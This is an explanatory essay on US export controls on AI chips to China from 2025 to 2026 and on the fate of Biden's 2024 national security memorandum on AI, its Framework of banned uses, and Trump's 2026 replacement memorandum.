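The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell such chips in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Liza Tobin, who worked on China for the NSC under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that this gave Beijing a "bridge" until it could make its own. The administration was stricter on equipment, and in August it told Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix that they would need individual licences to send tools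 to their own plants in China.

A larger change followed Trump's October summit with Xi Jinping. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the H100's processor and faster memory, so it scores nearly seven times as high as the H20.

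The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS would now review applications case by case, rather than presume denial as it had under Biden, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume the maker had shipped to American customers, and the exporter had to show that sales would not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test each batch. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China first enter the United States, where the government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff.

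Beijing then withheld approval for large-scale imports while around 600,000 H200s sat in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Washington had approved ten buyers, and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

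On 16 November 2026 BIS turned back to third countries with a rule requiring new licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS also told data centres and exporters to find out who owns their customers, to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips abroad. The diffusion rule had addressed these two problems among others, but it limited most of the world, while the new rule names five risky countries. Days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

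### Did the controls hold China back?

Nvidia's sales are weak evidence of whether the controls worked. China's share of the company's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, according to The Wire China. But total revenue rose from about $27 billion to about $130 billion, so sales to China almost tripled, to roughly $17 billion. China's share fell largely because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Sales to China might well have grown more without the controls, but these figures don't measure the difference.

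Critics of the controls cite Huawei's growth. Dossier's opinion piece *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026) argues that Washington gave Huawei a captive market. It reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for Huawei's software instead of Nvidia's. Even $12 billion would be less than Nvidia sold in China in 2024.

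The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei got some of its supply in breach of the controls from TSMC, which unknowingly made more than two million processors for it, according to an estimate officials gave to CSIS. BIS tightened its rules for chip plants after the news broke in 2024. China's trouble in making better chips is due partly to the 2022 rule and partly to the first Trump administration, which pressed the Dutch to withhold ASML's most advanced machines before the directorate existed.

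Smuggling is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed, "regretfully", that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. The senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought $12 billion worth of Nvidia's chips, some of which may have gone to China. Smuggling weakens the controls, but it also suggests that Chinese buyers cannot get enough of the chips they want at home.

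Both sides cite DeepSeek's R1 more than any other case. When DeepSeek released this reasoning model in January 2025, it performed close to OpenAI's best public model, and many commentators declared the controls a failure. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, for about two months on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and that BIS restricted a year later. R1 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule had a gap, but little evidence about the later rule that closed it. It also shows that skilled engineers can do a great deal with limited hardware, as the directorate's critics had predicted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem.

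In late 2026 the best Chinese models are a few months behind the best public American ones, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models. A lead of a few months is modest by the standard Sullivan set in 2022. Supporters of the controls say that China has plenty of talent, electricity and money, and that without the controls it might have caught up or gone ahead. Critics think that without them the gap would be much the same, and the United States would still have its customers and its leverage.

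The size of the gap does not show which is right, because nobody can observe what would have happened if China had been free to buy Nvidia's chips after 2022. Chinese developers would have had more compute but less reason to economize, and Huawei would have had fewer customers. Other factors also affect the gap, such as Chinese developers' ability to train on the answers of American models, which chip controls do not prevent.

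Treasury officials argued in 2021 that China would stay dependent if Washington kept selling to it, while the directorate said Beijing had already decided to end that dependence. The nearest thing to a test came in 2026, when Washington offered China the H200, a powerful chip. Beijing held back most of the shipments even though Chinese companies were short of computing power, which favours the directorate's reading of Beijing's intentions. But Beijing might have responded differently in 2022, because by 2026 the controls had been in place for more than three years, Huawei had a product to protect, and Chinese officials had seen how suddenly the supply could stop.

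## What did the 2024 AI memorandum order, and what became of it?

President Biden issued the AI memorandum on 24 October 2024. It dealt mainly with how American soldiers, spies and diplomats should use AI, but it also gave the government a role in testing and protecting private companies' models.

In section 4.8 of his executive order on AI, dated 30 October 2023, Biden told White House national security officials to write the memorandum, as Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. The White House budget office's March 2024 rules for AI across the government left a gap because they exempted national security systems, the computer systems behind intelligence, military command and classified work. Brianna Rosen, a former NSC official, told Just Security that the security agencies had been following a "fragmented patchwork" of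 their own rules.

Ben Buchanan gave a further reason in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview with Gregory Allen. The Pentagon had paid for most earlier military technologies, such as radar and nuclear weapons, so it understood and could shape them. It had not paid for the large general-purpose models of the 2020s and had little control over what companies released. The AI that defence officials had used for years consisted of systems built for one task.

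The memorandum also set out the strategic importance of the most advanced AI, a reason the 2022 chip rule had left out. The rule had instead cited concerns about Chinese weapons. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, some allies thought these concerns did not justify such a large change of policy. When Allen suggested that giving the broader reason earlier would have helped with allies, Buchanan doubted that anyone looks for such explanations in "dense regulatory documents on export controls".

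### Who wrote it?

Officials described the drafting as collective work and did not name an author. Jake Sullivan thanked colleagues from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the NSC staff. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), two unnamed senior officials mentioned only a policy process lasting about a year.

Maher Bitar, who coordinated intelligence and defence policy on the NSC staff, said publicly in June 2024 that the memorandum would be "speaking to many audiences at once" and that part of it would stay classified, according to CSIS. Buchanan, by then in the chief of staff's office, told Allen that the same people had written the memorandum and the administration's earlier AI documents. He described the memorandum's energy task as one "that we gave to ourselves", then added that the president had given it.

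The directorate's role is harder to establish. Tarun Chhabra's portfolio included AI, according to the Aspen Security Forum, so his office almost certainly contributed to the text. But Buchanan credited Chhabra by name only for the chip controls, and neither he nor Sullivan said which office wrote which part. Claims that the memorandum was Chhabra's work, or Bitar's, go beyond these accounts.

### The orders and their deadlines

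AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, contains dozens of orders. These are the main ones that bear on AI companies and the security agencies:

| Order | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a working group on buying AI | Pentagon and Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 23 November 2024 |
| Review intelligence priorities to cover threats to the AI industry | NSC staff and Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 22 January 2025 |
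| Look for ways to speed up visas | National security adviser | 22 January 2025 |
| Build classified tests of models' ability to aid cyberattacks | NSA | 21 February 2025 |
| Seek to build tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | 21 February 2025 |
| Test at least two frontier models before release | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
| List the weak points in the AI supply chain | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 22 April 2025 |
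| Streamline permits for data centres and power | White House chief of staff's office | None |

Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so of the dated orders in this table only the first fell due while he was president.

**Testing.** The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test advanced models, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. One official on the press call described the memorandum as the institute's "formal charter". The institute was to find out whether frontier models, which the memorandum defined as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge, could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously without human direction, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. It would then report to the developer and the national security adviser.

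The institute could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and companies could decline to take part. Buchanan presented this as a strength. Staff at the AI companies had told him they knew little about fields such as biology and were glad of help from government experts. A reporter on the press call asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' commitments binding. An official replied that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was about the government's own commitments.

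**Protection from spies.** Sullivan said that threats to the AI industry would become a top-tier intelligence priority, which meant more people and money. The committee that screens foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training methods or model weights. Agencies were to warn the companies about hackers and spies. *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, from the think tank CSET, describes this as a fair exchange, since the companies know more about AI and the government knows more about foreign threats. The companies did need help. In 2022, according to CSIS, criminals broke into Nvidia and took chip designs and the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees.

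**Visas.** Biden declared it a national security priority to let foreigners with AI skills enter and work in the United States. He ordered the State, Defense and Homeland Security Departments to use every legal power to bring them in quickly, and told officials to consider narrowing the grounds for extra security checks. This could shorten waits, but only Congress could raise the number of green cards, which Sullivan urged it to do.

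The White House had started working on electricity for AI data centres before the memorandum. In September 2024 the chief of staff, the head of the National Economic Council and Sullivan met the heads of AI companies, chipmakers, data centre builders and utilities to ask what was holding up construction. Buchanan said they called the meeting because they knew the memorandum was coming, and that companies had since told him permits were moving faster. Sullivan spoke of adding tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power, when total US generating capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts. CSIS notes that the White House could do little alone, because Congress controls the money and state and local governments control many of the permits.

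On 14 January 2025 Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites on federal land for very large AI data centres. Companies would lease the land, pay for construction and supply new clean power. Trump revoked the order that July but continued to offer federal land for data centres, without the clean power conditions.

**Adoption.** The working group on buying AI was to recommend rules that companies without experienced contracting teams could manage. The chief AI officers of the main security agencies were to form a group to align their policies. CSIS thought the memorandum identified the right obstacles, but warned that agencies had known about them for years and struggled to remove them.

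In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, given on the day of the release, Sullivan (2024) told officers at the National Defense University that the United States could have the best AI and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". He said experts had given him sharply different forecasts, from explosive growth within the decade to a plateau, and the government had to prepare for all of them. He argued that safety rules would speed up adoption, as early safety standards had let trains run faster. He also previewed the AI diffusion rule.

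### The Framework: banned uses, safeguards and waivers

The rules on how agencies could use AI were in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, which AGORA also reproduces. The framework applied to all new and existing AI in national security systems, while the memorandum was mostly about frontier models.

The Framework banned some uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or race from biometric data alone, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. Other uses counted as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output would be a principal basis for a decision with serious risks. For example, an AI system could not make the final decision on an asylum claim, but one that strongly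 influenced an officer's decision was high-impact, and the agency could use it with safeguards.

From April 2025, an agency with a high-impact use of AI had to write down the expected benefits and risks, test the system in realistic conditions, check it for bias, train its operators and keep a person accountable for the decisions. If the benefits did not clearly outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

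An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights, unacceptably obstruct critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to tell the national security adviser within three days. The Framework provided no way to waive a ban.

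### Nuclear weapons and diplomacy

One of the bans forbade agencies from removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already made the same commitment in nearly the same words.

On 16 November 2024, about three weeks after the Framework came out, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than the Framework's rule, which also covered the actions that inform the decision, such as the warning of an attack. A commander who acted on a false warning from an AI system would still satisfy the statement, because a human would have made the decision. The statement also had no means of verification.

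The two governments had held one formal meeting on AI before that. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, and in May 2024 Chhabra and the State Department's Seth Center led the American delegation in Geneva. Sullivan described the meeting as "candid and constructive". CSIS thinks the Americans probably raised nuclear decisions there.

The administration had more success gathering support for its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which commits governments to principles but is not legally binding. Buchanan counted 56 supporting countries by December 2024, and under the Framework American forces were to follow the declaration. Allen contrasted this with a UN group on autonomous weapons that had failed in ten years to agree even on a definition. A non-binding declaration is easier to agree on, however, and Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international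 law, told Just Security that only treaties could close the legal gap. He also objected that the declaration commits states to minimizing unintended bias, while human rights law obliges them to eliminate discrimination.

### Could the agencies police themselves?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, was asked by Just Security whether the memorandum placed meaningful limits on the security agencies.

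 His answer was "kind of, maybe". Most critics agreed that the principles were good and worried about who would enforce them.

Ashley Deeks, a former NSC lawyer, pointed out that agencies had to report to the president and the national security adviser but not to Congress. The Framework let each agency judge its own riskiest uses, but Deeks wanted other departments to review them, as they reportedly do for targeted killings. Rosen saw a risk of an intelligence agency "grading its own homework" on waivers. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, added that the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdogs had repeatedly failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling.

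Patel also found the bans narrow, because an agency that may not target someone "solely" for their speech can usually cite another factor. Reviewers for DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made the same complaint and thought the term "national security systems" too broad.

Officials had answers to some of these concerns. They told reporters that a group of government lawyers was working through new legal questions and that the Framework was easy to update. Departments had to publish the number of waivers each year, and civil liberties officers had to describe the waivers in their annual reports. According to GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*, Conrad Stosz, head of policy at the AI Safety Institute, argued that the guardrails would let agencies innovate quickly while protecting rights. Officials said the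 classified annex was mainly about threats from adversaries, which would mean that most of the rules for American agencies were public.

These replies address secrecy better than enforcement. A published count shows how often agencies set the safeguards aside, but not whether they had good reason, and every official who could object worked for the executive branch. The Framework was designed to be easy for officials to update, which also made it easy for a later president to drop. Patel had warned that the documents might not outlast the administration.

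### What survived January 2025?

Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office and three days later told officials to review everything done under it. He did not revoke the memorandum, which stayed formally in force for another sixteen months.

The testing orders had made the most visible progress. By December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release. That month the institute published its results for OpenAI's o1. It had tested an Anthropic model shortly before the memorandum came out. If the earlier test counts, the institute met its target of testing two models before Biden left office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre remained the industry's main contact in government and still offered voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

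Outsiders have less evidence of what became of the other orders. The memorandum required the main departments to report to the president on their work by July 2025, but no one was required to publish the reports. The government kept pushing to adopt AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

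### Trump's replacement

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance", a phrase that appears to cover the Framework. In its *Fact Sheet*, the White House accused the old memorandum of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and leaving them dependent on single vendors. The first charge has some basis in the text, since the Framework made promoting equity and inclusion part of chief AI officers' duties. The second is hard to reconcile with Biden's order to change procurement so that agencies could choose among many AI systems.

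| | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of companies' models before public release | Voluntary tests by the AI Safety Institute, with classified tests by other agencies | No equivalent order, though agencies may run joint attack exercises with willing companies |
| Tests of systems the government uses | Left to each agency, with minimum standards for high-impact uses | Standard methods from the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, and a test range |
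| Safeguards | Lists of banned and high-impact uses, minimum practices and waivers | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, with detailed policy to follow in 90 days |
| Security of AI companies | Higher intelligence priority, warnings to companies and a review of the supply chain | Partnerships on threat intelligence, staff vetting and data centre security |
| Control over suppliers | No comparable rule | No company may disable or materially change a system without government approval |

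Testing changed the most. The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM–25* (2024), which Biden addressed to the Commerce Secretary among others, gave Commerce the job of finding out whether a model on public sale could help someone build a weapon. Trump's memorandum is not addressed to Commerce and gives no agency that job. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the change as bringing testing in-house. That description is incomplete, because Biden's memorandum had already left agencies to test the systems they meant to use.

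Biden and Trump wanted much the same thing for the security of AI companies, but Trump's text is more specific. It offers companies help vetting staff and stopping distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers.

Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees "more continuity than change" in the policy for security agencies. Both presidents made human commanders accountable for what AI does. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says Trump's text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it as a sign of growing caution. These assessments differ partly because they use different baselines. The new memorandum is more cautious than Trump's first year in office, but its public text has far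 fewer specific limits than Biden's Framework. For example, it contains no rule on nuclear decisions, although that does not mean the policy has changed.

The new memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The rule came out of a dispute with Anthropic, where Chhabra now works. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Trump also banned unlawful surveillance, but Nguyen notes that he did not specify whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban into law.
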